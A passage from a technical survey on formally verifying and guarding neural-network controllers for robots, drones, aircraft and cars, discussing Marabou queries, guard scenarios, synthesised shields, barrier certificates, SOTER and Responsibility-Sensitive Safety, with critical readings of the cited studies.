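### Selecting among 780 navigation networks

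Amir, Corsi and colleagues used verification to choose between trained networks. They trained 780 networks for mapless navigation, 260 with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms, and ran six queries on each network, or 4,680 in total. Three were single-step collision queries, which check whether the network would steer towards a very close obstacle ahead, on the left or on the right. The other three checked for loops: alternating turns, a full circle to the left and a full circle to the right.

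The researchers trained so many networks because two with similar success rates may fail in different ways, and it is easier to discard a bad network than to repair it. The queries exposed networks that could make the robot collide or turn forever, and experiments on a physical robot confirmed that these networks were flawed. The researchers also used verification to identify overly cautious networks, which would miss shorter routes.

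In a comparison, the verifier did better than gradient attacks, which start from some input and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that favours the unwanted action. An attack can be fast when violations are common, but if it fails, the engineer can't tell whether the network is correct or the search got stuck, so a failed attack can never justify keeping a network.

An UNSAT answer in this study does not rule out every violation, because the queries count only violations that exceed a small margin, called slack. Slack can keep rounding errors from producing doubtful counterexamples. For the two-distance robot, FORWARD beats LEFT by at most 0.3 when *d* ≤ 0.2. With a slack of 0.3, the query would return UNSAT even though the robot would still drive at the obstacle. A realistic slack for such a small network would be much smaller, but any slack above zero can miss narrow violations. Some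 queries also timed out, which leaves the property undecided.

### What verification found in 120 networks

Corsi and colleagues applied verification to the training method that counts scenario violations as separate costs. They selected 60 networks from ordinary training and 60 trained with all three turning rules, all of which succeeded in more than 85% of their runs. Marabou then checked each network against each rule, with limits of 36 hours and 6 GB of memory per query.

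| Rule | Training | Violation found (SAT) | Proved to obey (UNSAT) | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid back-and-forth rotation | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With scenarios | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| Avoid turns larger than 180° | Ordinary | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | With scenarios | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| Avoid turning when clear | Ordinary | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With scenarios | 9 | 34 | 17 |

For each rule, Marabou proved that more than half of the networks trained with scenarios obeyed it, but it proved this for none of the ordinary networks. With 60 networks in each group, differences this large cannot plausibly be luck. They are also better evidence than the falling violation counts during training, which cover only the situations that the simulator happened to produce.

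Over a third of the scenario-trained networks still had an input that made them turn back and forth, although this behavior had nearly disappeared during training. Some of these inputs may be harmless in practice, because the verifier can combine readings that no real room would produce.

SAT also doesn't show how common the violating inputs are. Corsi's thesis proposes measuring this with a violation rate, the share of the permitted input region in which the network breaks the property. His tool, ProVe, repeatedly divides the region into smaller boxes and checks each one. For the two-distance robot, the network chooses FORWARD in 10% of the region where *d* ≤ 0.2. The measure can be informative. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, collisions fell from 14.21% to 0.72% as the violation rate fell from about 50% to about 5%. But it is not an upper bound on the probability of failure,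 as Corsi claims, because a robot that spends half its time in tight corners will encounter the violating 10% far more often than one time in ten.

The timeouts are harder to interpret. The rule on large turns produced the most, as one would expect from a query that contains at least seven copies of the network. But the rule on turning when the way is clear seems to need only one copy, with 64 ReLUs, and 17 of its queries still timed out, while the two-copy queries for back-and-forth rotation all finished. Corsi and colleagues don't explain this. They also don't print their encodings, so it is unclear whether the query on large turns forbids the seventh turn, as the rule's description implies, or the ninth, the first that the printed code penalises. Faster solvers have appeared since 2022, and running one on the 45 undecided queries would be an easy way to learn more.

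### Are the networks safe in any environment?

Corsi and colleagues say their verification proved that the method generates agents that are safe to deploy in "*any* environment". This is partly right, because the UNSAT answers don't depend on a map. If a network provably never turns left and then right, it won't do so in an unfamiliar room. For the rules with memory, though, the proofs assume that each turn is exactly 30° and that nothing moves in the meantime. If a person walks past during the turn, the second set of readings no longer follows from the first, and the proof doesn't apply. The proofs also assume that the robot takes the highest-scoring action. During training, actions were chosen at random according to probabilities assigned by the policy, and a robot that kept choosing this way could break a rule despite an UNSAT answer.

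The word "safe" is the larger problem, because all three rules are about turning and none covers collisions. A network that always outputs FORWARD would satisfy every rule, and Marabou could prove it, even though the robot would drive into any wall ahead of it. The 85% success requirement excludes such a network from the table, but it is an ordinary test result and allows up to 15% of runs to fail, some perhaps through collisions.

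The table doesn't establish that any one network obeys all three rules. With 38, 41 and 34 proofs among 60 networks, anywhere from none to 34 could have passed every query. Corsi and colleagues list as a limitation that the method does not completely guarantee safe policies. They have shown that training with scenarios makes it much more likely that a verifier can prove a chosen rule about turning. A single-step collision query, like those in the navigation study, would have come closer to testing safety on the same 120 networks.

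## Can the guarded controller and its vehicle be proved safe together?

Even an UNSAT answer to a collision query shows only that the network never chooses a particular action for particular readings. Engineers who add guard scenarios and install the controller in a robot also need to know whether the guarded network obeys the rule and whether the robot stays safe as it moves.

A proof about the network alone is not enough, as the invented robot with two distances shows. Suppose a wall touches the robot's left side, so *l* = 0. The network then scores FORWARD at 2*d* and LEFT at 0.1, so it never turns into the wall while it has more than 0.05 of space ahead. A verifier could prove this from the weights. But if an engineer adds FrontGuard, which blocks FORWARD when *d* ≤ 0.2, the controller turns into the wall whenever 0.05 < *d* ≤ 0.2. The guard for one rule makes the controller break another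 that the network obeyed on its own, so engineers have to analyse the network and the scenarios together.

A proof about the guarded network does not cover the robot's motion. If the robot travels too far between decisions, it can obey FrontGuard and still hit the obstacle. To rule this out, engineers need a model of the closed loop, which is the controller plus the vehicle and surroundings it affects.

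### Letting the network choose anything

A model checker can treat Katz's network scenario as able to produce any of its possible outputs, so the safety properties it proves hold for every network limited to those outputs. Katz suggests using such a check to look for deadlocks whenever someone adds a rule.

In his example, one guard blocks the output *y*₁ whenever *x*₁ > 0 and *x*₂ < *x*₁. Another modeller worries that the network might always choose *y*₂, and adds a guard that blocks *y*₂ after three *y*₂ in a row. The inputs *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1 meet the first guard's condition. If the sensor keeps reporting them, the program runs as follows:

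| Evaluation | Consecutive *y*₂ so far | Blocked | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *y*₁ | *y*₂ |
| 2 | 1 | *y*₁ | *y*₂ |
| 3 | 2 | *y*₁ | *y*₂ |
| 4 | 3 | *y*₁, *y*₂ | None |

Katz says three repetitions of the input could cause the deadlock, but his second guard still allows the third *y*₂, so the program stops at the fourth evaluation. Retraining the network would not help, because the deadlock does not depend on the network's scores. Engineers could let the second guard block *y*₂ only when *y*₁ is available, or add an output that no guard may block.

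The inputs are real numbers, but the checker only needs to distinguish those that meet the first guard's condition from those that don't. With a count from 0 to 3, these two classes make eight combinations. The checker also assumes that the surroundings can produce any sequence of readings. If the real sensor could never report such inputs four times in a row, this run would be a false alarm.

Assuming the network can output any action can also cause false alarms. Suppose the invented robot has FrontGuard but no LeftGuard, and an engineer checks whether it can turn into a wall touching its left side. The checker reports that it can at *d* = 0.8, because LEFT is available, but the real network would drive forward. A verifier can prove that the network never ranks LEFT first when *d* > 0.2 and *l* ≤ 0.2, since FORWARD then scores more than 0.2 and LEFT only 0.1. The engineer can add this fact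 to the checker's model as a scenario that blocks LEFT in that region. This removes the false alarm at *d* = 0.8 but leaves the real one at *d* = 0.1.

The verifier has proved only that LEFT is not the network's first choice. If another guard blocked FORWARD in the same region, the controller could still choose LEFT as the network's second choice, and the added scenario would hide a real fault. With that scenario added, the proof also covers only this network instead of every network.

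Proving liveness nearly always requires facts about the real network. If a checker assumes that the network can output anything, it must allow for a network that outputs STOP forever, so it cannot prove that the robot arrives. Katz left proofs of such systems' overall correctness to future work.

### Proofs over unlimited time

Engineers can prove that the robot never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs, by finding an invariant. This is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and no step can take the robot out of it.

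For the invented robot with both guards and STOP, *d* > 0 is an invariant, assuming that FORWARD moves the robot by 0.15, LEFT turns it 90° on the spot, the sensors are exact and nothing else moves.

| Action | When the guards allow it | Front distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FORWARD | *d* > 0.2 | *d* − 0.15, which is above 0.05 |
| LEFT | *l* > 0.2 | The old *l*, which is above 0.2 |
| STOP | Always | *d*, unchanged |

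If the robot starts with *d* > 0, it never hits what is in front of it, whichever network it uses. Without LeftGuard, the proof fails in the LEFT row at *l* = 0. If a person can walk towards the robot, the proof fails in the STOP row, and adding guards cannot fix this because the robot has no action that moves it away from the person.

Invariants are hard to guess by hand for most vehicles. A barrier certificate defines one with a function that gives each state a number. Unsafe states have values above a threshold, and the proof shows that the system's value never crosses it. A Lyapunov function is used to prove liveness, because its value keeps falling until the system reaches its goal.

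Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two. If *f* gives the next state and π is the controller, a function *V* is a certificate when, for some α > β and ε > 0,

$$\begin{aligned} V(x) &\le \beta && \text{for every initial state } x \\ V(x) - V(f(x, \pi(x))) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{for every non-goal state with } V(x) \le \beta \\ V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every unsafe state } x \end{aligned}$$

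*V* starts at or below β and falls at every step before the goal, so the system cannot reach an unsafe state, where *V* is at least α. If *V* also has a lower bound *m*, it can fall by ε at most (β − *m*)/ε times, so the system must eventually reach the goal. Each condition involves at most one step, so the verifier doesn't have to chain together a copy of the controller for every step of a journey.

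### Training and checking a certificate

The certificate is itself a neural network. Mandal and colleagues first train a controller by reinforcement learning, then train it further together with the certificate. The training loss measures how far sampled states are from meeting the conditions. When the loss reaches zero, the solver Marabou searches for a state that still breaks a condition. If it finds one, the researchers add nearby states to the training data and repeat the training and the search. If it finds none, the conditions hold for every state in the query, including those the training never sampled.

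They tested this on a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another. The controller sets two thrusts, each up to one newton in either direction, based on the craft's position and velocity in a plane. The speed limit falls from about 0.22 metres per second at ten metres from the target to 0.2 at the target.

Ordinary training produced controllers that docked reliably but often broke the speed limit. In 4,000 simulated runs, a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons always docked but obeyed the limit in 30% of runs. A network with 32 neurons per layer obeyed it in 5% of runs, and one with 64 obeyed it in all of them. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, so checking whole journeys would have required at least 50 linked copies of the controller. Checking the certificate requires one copy of the controller and two of the certificate. At the network sizes the researchers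 chose, that is 160 hidden neurons instead of at least 2,000.

Even so, the plain method succeeded only once, for starting positions within one metre of the target in each direction. The researchers then fixed the certificate's value in advance for goal and unsafe states, so the network had less to learn. This worked in all five trials for starts within two metres and in two of five trials for starts within three metres. At four metres, every trial reached the 12-hour time limit.

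They extended the proof to a larger region by linking several controllers, each with its own certificate. Each controller guides the craft into the region covered by the next one inward, and the innermost controller docks it. With five stages, they proved safe docking from anywhere within 11 metres in each direction. The fastest sequence took about 5.7 hours, counting only the quickest of five trials at each stage.

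This is much stronger evidence about a vehicle than the turning proofs for the Turtlebot3, because it covers motion, safety and arrival together. However, its time guarantee is weak, because the researchers set ε, the minimum fall in *V* per step, to 10⁻⁷. If *V* could fall from 1 to −10, the value they gave to goal states, the conditions would allow 110 million steps before docking. Rounding could also matter, because 10⁻⁷ is about the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1, although training aimed for a fall a thousand times larger.

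The proof also assumes that the craft follows a simplified model of orbital motion exactly, with no disturbances, and it checks the speed limit only at each time step. The controller has no guards, but Mandal and colleagues plan to explore shields and scenario-based programming as extensions. For guards without memory, engineers could replace π(*x*) with the guarded choice. If the guards have memory, the certificate would also need the scenarios' states as inputs, because the controller could act differently in the same position.

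Several later papers address how much computation it takes to check certificates, including *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) checks certificates dynamically. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers systems that influence one another. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a large language model proposes certificates, and automated solvers or the proof assistant Lean verify them. Using an unreliable model this way is reasonable because a bad proposal should fail verification.

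### Shields and the game against the environment

A guard blocks an action that its rule forbids now. A shield can also block an action that is harmless now but would leave no permitted action later.

Katz's two rules show the difference if the surroundings can produce readings like (2, 1) at most twice in a row. The guarded program can still deadlock if the network chooses *y*₂ on two ordinary readings in a row and (2, 1) then arrives twice. The first forces a third *y*₂, and the second leaves no permitted output. A shield would prevent this by blocking *y*₂ on an ordinary reading whenever the previous output was also *y*₂. The original rules allow *y*₂ there, but that is the last point at which the controller can be sure of avoiding deadlock.

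A synthesis program finds such restrictions by treating control as a game. In each turn, the environment chooses the readings *e* and the controller replies with an action *s*. The program starts with *W*₀, the set of all states in which no rule has been broken, and repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force a violation:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, q \in W_k : \text{for every } e \text{ there is an } s \text{ with } \delta(q, e, s) \in W_k \,\}$$

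Here δ gives the next state. When the set stops shrinking, it is the winning region, the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever. The shield allows any action that keeps the system inside this region. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, call this reactive synthesis and explain that its guarantee holds whatever the environment does, though this covers only behaviour the model allows. If the model gives probabilities for the environment's behaviour, synthesis can instead limit the chance of failure.

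Engineers usually write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◯ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. For example, □(LEFT → ◯¬LEFT) forbids two left turns in a row. The standard version uses only statements that are true or false, so engineers have to divide speeds and distances into categories by hand.

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, remove this restriction. In their running example, the environment chooses an integer *x* and the controller an integer *y*:

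$$\square\big[(x < 10 \to \bigcirc(y > 9)) \land (x \ge 10 \to y \le x)\big]$$

Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the network proposes 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four outputs are allowed. In the fifth step, *y* must be above 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield changes 11 to 10, the only integer that satisfies both rules.

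To build the shield, their method replaces each numerical condition with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula for how the conditions depend on each other. For instance, when *x* is at least 10, *y* cannot be both at most 9 and greater than *x*. A standard synthesis tool then solves the game, and at run time a constraint solver turns the result back into a number. The solver can choose the permitted value closest to the network's output, which would suit Aurora because its network outputs no second choice.

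On 13 specifications from earlier work, this method produced a corrected output in about 0.16 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.56 for the previous method. Both are well under the 100 milliseconds available for each decision in a robot that makes ten a second. The researchers also offer a faster construction that follows one winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. It is safe but can override acceptable actions because they differ from that strategy.

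Sometimes no shield can satisfy the specification. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) give a similar pair of rules, in which the next *y* must exceed 1 if *x* < 2, and *y* must be less than *x* if *x* ≥ 2. If the environment sets *x* to 1 and then 2, the second *y* must be an integer strictly between 1 and 2, and none exists. Their method searches for short sequences like this, which engineers can use to see why the rules conflict. It resembles Katz's deadlock query, but it finds the conflict before the shield is built.

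### Using the shield only where it is needed

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* addresses the time a shield takes at every decision. The researchers trained over 250 agents for Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, and examined the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, yet verification found unsafe inputs for all five. In further runs without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. A full shield reduced these to zero but made the computation 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

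The researchers therefore divide the input space into small regions and use sampling to estimate where the network is safe. Marabou then checks the regions that look safe and moves any with a counterexample into the unsafe group. This left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, so the researchers merge nearby ones to speed up lookup. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which can lead to unnecessary shield calls that take time but don't reduce safety. At run time, the controller calls the shield only in these merged regions.

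| Task | Slowdown with full shield | Steps that still use the shield | Slowdown with guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times | 29% to 45% | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1% to 62% | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

Verifying each Particle World network took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours. The researchers skipped verification for mapless navigation to save time, so those figures have only a probabilistic guarantee. They measured the shield's slowdowns relative to a very small network and gave each shield 1,000 formulas to check, so the ratios would differ on another system.

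More recent work tries to make shields easier to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes them from a reduced model that leaves out features irrelevant to safety. It can also replace probabilities with an adversary's choices to get a worst-case guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. It includes a proof that if a shield never blocks every action, a controller can always keep complying with it.

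### Guards compared with shields

Hand-written guard scenarios and synthesised shields both correct the network from outside, and neither needs access to its weights.

| | Guard scenarios | Synthesised shield |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | No selected action breaks a guard's rule, but the program may deadlock | The whole specification holds and an allowed action always exists, if the model is right |
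| Model of the surroundings | Not needed to run the guards | Needed when the rules concern the results of actions |
| Readability | Each rule is a short program | The specification can be short, but the generated restrictions may be hard to trace |
| Adding a rule | Add a scenario and check for deadlock again | Extend the specification and synthesise again |

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of handling unsafe actions. A list of if-statements can reject an action quickly but can replace it only with a default action, which may not always be available. A solver can find a safe alternative now but cannot guarantee that one will exist later. Guard scenarios are not limited to a default action, because they can use the network's own ranking to find a replacement, but they don't look ahead.

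Guards like FrontGuard and synthesized shields differ less in modelling than they seem to. An engineer who sets FrontGuard's threshold at 0.2 has made unwritten assumptions about speed, sensor error and how other objects move. Shield synthesis requires engineers to state whichever of these assumptions the specification depends on, which takes more work but lets others check them. Neither approach needs a physical model for a rule about the order of actions, such as the ban on two left turns in a row.

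Adding a rule to a shield can be quick. In the Particle World study, synthesizing the shield took under three seconds, while verifying the network took hours. Understanding the resulting shield is harder, because one new rule can change which actions it allows in situations the rule doesn't mention. With guards, an engineer can see which scenario blocked an action and read its condition.

Engineers could also combine scenarios with synthesis. Scenarios already form a state machine with defined blocks, so a synthesis program could use them as the rules of the game and add only the restrictions needed to avoid deadlock. The original rules would stay readable, and the generated part would probably be smaller than a complete shield. Katz's example needs just one such restriction when the surroundings are limited as described above. On a real vehicle, the number would depend on how many rules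 interact and how freely the surroundings can behave.

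## What has been proposed and built for drones, aircraft and cars?

Katz and Elyasaf gave drones and autonomous vehicles as examples of where engineers now use trained networks. However, no preprint from 2021 to 2026 appears to describe a drone or car that combines such a network with scenarios and verification, though a company or a paper published elsewhere may have done so. The reported experiments used network traffic, job scheduling and a ground robot, the Turtlebot3. The robot is the closest published case because researchers trained its networks with scenarios, verified them and added guards, although in separate studies.

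Most work on drones, aircraft and cars has combined two of the three techniques (deep learning, formal verification and scenario-based programming), or approximations of them. Aviation researchers have verified trained networks without using scenarios. Drone researchers have added a formally verified supervisor to an untrusted controller. Car researchers have written rules that can overrule a learned planner, and others have analysed scenario programs for cars without learned components.

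### A quadrotor flown by scenarios

The earliest flying example uses scenarios alone. In 2011, Harel, Marron and colleagues, in *Behavioral Programming, Decentralized Control, and Multiple Time Scales*, described a scenario program that stabilises a quadrotor, a craft with four fixed rotors that steers only by changing their speeds. If *T* is the thrust of the front, right, back or left rotor, the program has to control four quantities:

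$$\begin{aligned} \text{Thrust} &= T_F + T_R + T_B + T_L & \text{Roll} &= T_R - T_L \\ \text{Yaw} &= \lambda (T_F - T_R + T_B - T_L) & \text{Pitch} &= T_F - T_B \end{aligned}$$

Here λ relates a rotor's lift to its twisting force. One group of four scenarios compares the measured flight with the desired flight and computes the four forces needed, using PID control, a standard feedback method. A second group of four scenarios turns those forces into rotor speeds. Each scenario in this group requests small speed changes that bring one force closer to its target, and blocks the opposite changes if the force strays too far.

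Suppose the craft must raise its nose. Speeding up the front rotor by one step increases pitch, but also thrust and yaw. The pitch, thrust and yaw scenarios then all request a slower back rotor, which adds another step of pitch and cancels the changes in thrust and yaw. The pitch scenario contains no code for thrust or yaw, because separate scenarios keep those on target. When all four forces reach their targets, a low-priority event sends the new speeds to the rotors.

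In a detailed MATLAB/Simulink simulation, the program kept the quadrotor stable. Harel and colleagues did not compare the program with an ordinary controller or prove anything about the quadrotor's flight.

Their design does address a problem that any guard on a drone would face. Every step of a scenario program waits for the slowest scenario, and the second group needs about 1,000 events for each sensor sample, compared with about 10 for the first. They therefore ran the groups as separate programs that exchange messages. As a result, one program can no longer block another's events immediately. In another example, a vehicle blocks movement to the north for 10 time steps after a warning from an outside adviser, but it only checks for warnings every few steps. For a drone ordered out of an airspace, engineers would have to add that delay to the safety margin.

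### SOTER, a supervisor for untrusted controllers

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming framework that switches a drone between two controllers. The advanced controller, which can be a trained network, flies well but has no proof of safety. The safe controller is slower or more cautious, and engineers prove in advance that it keeps the drone within a safe region. A decision module checks the drone's state at a fixed interval and selects which controller to use. This design follows the Simplex architecture, which came from avionics. SOTER adds a provably safe way to return control to the advanced controller, and a compiler that generates the switching code.

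The decision module switches to the safe controller when

$$\text{Reach}(s, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq \varphi_{\text{safe}}$$

The left side is the set of states the drone could reach from its current state *s* within two intervals, whatever the controller did, as the asterisk indicates. If any of those states is outside the safe region, the safe controller takes over. Looking two intervals ahead leaves time for the next check and for the safe controller to respond. In the sample code Δ is 150 milliseconds, so a drone that can fly at 5 metres per second could cover 1.5 metres in two intervals. This margin comes from a model of how the drone moves, whereas FrontGuard uses a fixed threshold.

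The proof doesn't depend on the advanced controller's weights, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without redoing the proof. However, SOTER ignores the controller's output entirely during a takeover, whereas a guard scenario still uses the network's ranking.

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that patrols a simulated city. They used three supervised modules:

- The steering module keeps the drone close to its planned path. Its advanced controller came with the PX4 autopilot, and its safe controller came from a tool that constructs controllers with a proof.
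- The planning module checks that the path itself avoids obstacles. Desai and colleagues deliberately put bugs in its path planner.
- The battery module lands the drone if the charge left after two more intervals of the worst possible use might be too little for a landing. It returns control once the charge is above 85%.

The drone took 10 seconds to fly a test circuit with the advanced controller alone, 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone. The advanced controller alone could cause collisions. SOTER avoided most of the extra time that the safe controller alone took.

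The longer test covered 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres of simulated flight. The safe controllers took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in charge for more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough.

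Desai and colleagues say that SOTER ensures safety. This is true of their mathematical model but not of this simulation. They believe an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent the crashes, but they had not yet tried it. Their explanation is plausible because all 34 crashes had the same cause. They ran no matching 104-hour test without SOTER, so the number of crashes it prevented is unknown. The experiments included flights on a real 3DR Iris drone, but the crash and takeover figures come only from simulation.

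The case study also assumed that the drone knows its own position within stated bounds, that all obstacles are fixed and mapped in advance, and that there is no wind. Desai and colleagues show a learned controller straying dangerously from a figure-of-eight course, but the patrol used PX4's steering controller instead. The study is good evidence that engineers can put a supervisor on a drone, but weaker evidence about learned controllers.

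*Programming Safe Robotics Systems* (Desai, Qadeer and Seshia) presents Drona, a related toolchain for the software that makes a drone's high-level decisions, rather than its steering. Engineers write this software as state machines in P, a language Microsoft had used to develop USB drivers for Windows. A testing tool explores the different orders in which events can occur, using simple models in place of the learned parts and the physical world. While the drone flies, monitors check whether those models still hold, and start a recovery procedure if they don't. P's machines respond to events much as scenarios do, but they communicate by sending messages to each other's queues. Unlike a new scenario, a new machine can't block an event across the whole program.

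In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) moved the framework to the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robotics software, and tested it on several simulated robots that share a surveillance task.

### Collision avoidance between aircraft

The best-known verified networks in aviation belong to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up advice for each encounter in a large table. To replace the table, researchers trained 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two speeds, and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to either side. These networks were the first large test of Reluplex, in 2017.

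*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) reports about 50 verified safety-related properties of ACAS Xu. One is that a network gives no alert if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so a network could satisfy all of them and still let two aircraft collide after a series of individually reasonable decisions.

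Genin and colleagues therefore asked whether anyone could prove a network safe over a whole encounter. They used a simplified two-dimensional game in which two aircraft approach each other at constant horizontal speed and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every time step. The intruder tries to cause a collision and can accelerate up or down at up to 0.15 units. The defending aircraft can accelerate at up to 0.2 units. Its controller is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning to avoid the intruder while changing altitude as little as possible.

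They sorted the possible states by how much the next decision matters. In a "safeable" state, the aircraft can still escape on the next step whatever it does now. In a "critical" state, it can escape only if it chooses a suitable acceleration now. In an "unsafe" state, escape is no longer certain. If the network chooses correctly in every critical state, an encounter that starts in a safeable or critical state never becomes unsafe. A solver then only has to check the critical states, one step at a time, instead of following every possible encounter to its end.

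Genin and colleagues divided the state space into 23.2 million small cubes, of which 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical. The solver proved the network safe in 21,400 of these, about 12%. Over 90% of the remaining critical cubes contained a counterexample.

That is a poor result for a network this small on a task this simple, but most of the failures would rarely matter in ordinary flight. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube. The counterexamples also assume an intruder that always makes the worst possible move. Some may be harmless, because Genin and colleagues replaced the exact limits on safe acceleration with simpler, stricter ones.

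The same calculation gives the safe accelerations for each critical cube, so a guard could block all others in that cube and leave the network's choices unchanged in the remaining 99.2% of the space. The guarded aircraft would be safe within the game's rules if the stricter limits leave at least one acceleration in each cube. Genin and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Landing by camera

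A network that lands an aircraft from camera images is harder to verify than ACAS Xu's networks, which take only a few numbers as input, because the engineer has to specify which images the camera could produce. Otherwise, the solver can choose any pixel values, and most of the counterexamples it finds will be images that no camera would capture on approach to a runway.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) solve this in *NNLander-VeriF* by writing the camera as a second neural network, with weights set by hand from the geometry of the lens and the two edges of the runway. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, and perspective is not piecewise linear, so they first convert the aircraft's position into coordinates that handle the nonlinear part of the calculation. They then connect the camera network *C* to the trained controller *N* to form one network that takes the aircraft's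 position and returns a control action.

They then divide the possible positions into regions. For each region Ξᵢ, a model of the aircraft's motion gives a set of actions *Uᵢ* that keep the landing safe. The verifier has to prove

$$\forall \zeta \in \Xi_i:\; N(C(\zeta)) \in U_i$$

which is an ordinary query about a network's inputs and outputs.

In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's simulated example, the camera has 16 × 16 black-or-white pixels, and the controller is a neural network with two layers of 128 neurons. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second, already lined up with the runway, and the network controls only its pitch. Calculating the allowed actions took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each setting tried, and the verifier then took an average of 76 seconds per region. At that rate, all 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry give times for 100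 random regions and for the first 500, and report that the network was safe.

That verdict covers only one property, that the aircraft avoids an unsafe region around a point 200 metres up with a pitch of one radian. The motion check extends 20 steps ahead, or two seconds of flight. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also define properties such as eventually reaching ground level and stopping before the end of the runway, but they don't report verifying them. The printed algorithm also mistakenly overwrites its verdict after each region, so it returns only the result for the last one.

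The important contribution is the hand-built camera network, which makes it possible to answer a question about aircraft positions with existing tools. The camera model leaves out image noise, and the motion model leaves out wind. The example is too small and idealised to count as evidence that a camera-guided aircraft can land safely.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson (2025) calculates a limit on the probability of an error, given that perception will sometimes fail. The case studies are models of an aircraft that taxis by camera and of an F1Tenth car (a small racing car used in research) that steers by laser scanner. The method separately analyses each situation a vehicle passes through and combines the results, so it can give a limit even when nobody knows the order of the situations in advance.

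### Rules over learned driving

Researchers have applied scenario-based programming to cars mainly to specify how the cars communicate. Joel Greenyer and colleagues used the ScenarioTools modelling suite to describe cars approaching roadworks that close one lane. A controller exchanges messages with the cars and tells each one to stop or go. ScenarioTools can check whether a controller exists that always satisfies the rules, whatever order the cars arrive in. This work combines scenarios with formal analysis but has no learned component.

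The main set of hand-written rules for learned driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. RSS turns common driving duties, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. A separate planner, which may be a trained network, proposes how to drive, and the rules restrict its choices.

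For a car following another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

The rear car travels at *v_r* and the front car at *v_f*. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its hardest, *b*_max. The rear car is still accelerating at up to *a* during its response time ρ, which gives the first two terms, and then brakes at only *b*_min, which gives the third. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, and the plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

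Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b*_min = 4 and *b*_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4 \text{ metres}$$

This is about two seconds of driving. If the gap is only 35 metres, the rear car must start braking within half a second, at 4 metres per second squared or more, and keep braking until the gap is safe again. In a scenario program, a guard could enforce this by blocking every requested acceleration above −4 metres per second squared.

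Rear-end collisions are impossible if the rear car follows the rule and all the assumptions hold, so the argument for RSS depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the required gap falls from 40 metres to 22. The smaller gap makes it harder for other cars to cut in and lets traffic flow better, but it is unsafe if the road is wet and the car can't brake that hard. The formula also needs the correct distance and speed of the car in front, so the rule can't be applied if a perception network misses that car.

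RSS avoids the kind of deadlock that FrontGuard and LeftGuard could cause. In a single lane, RSS makes the rear car responsible for the gap, so a car never has to keep going because another is close behind. It can therefore always brake, as long as it brakes no harder than the *b*_max that other drivers use to set their gaps.

### Testing with traffic situations

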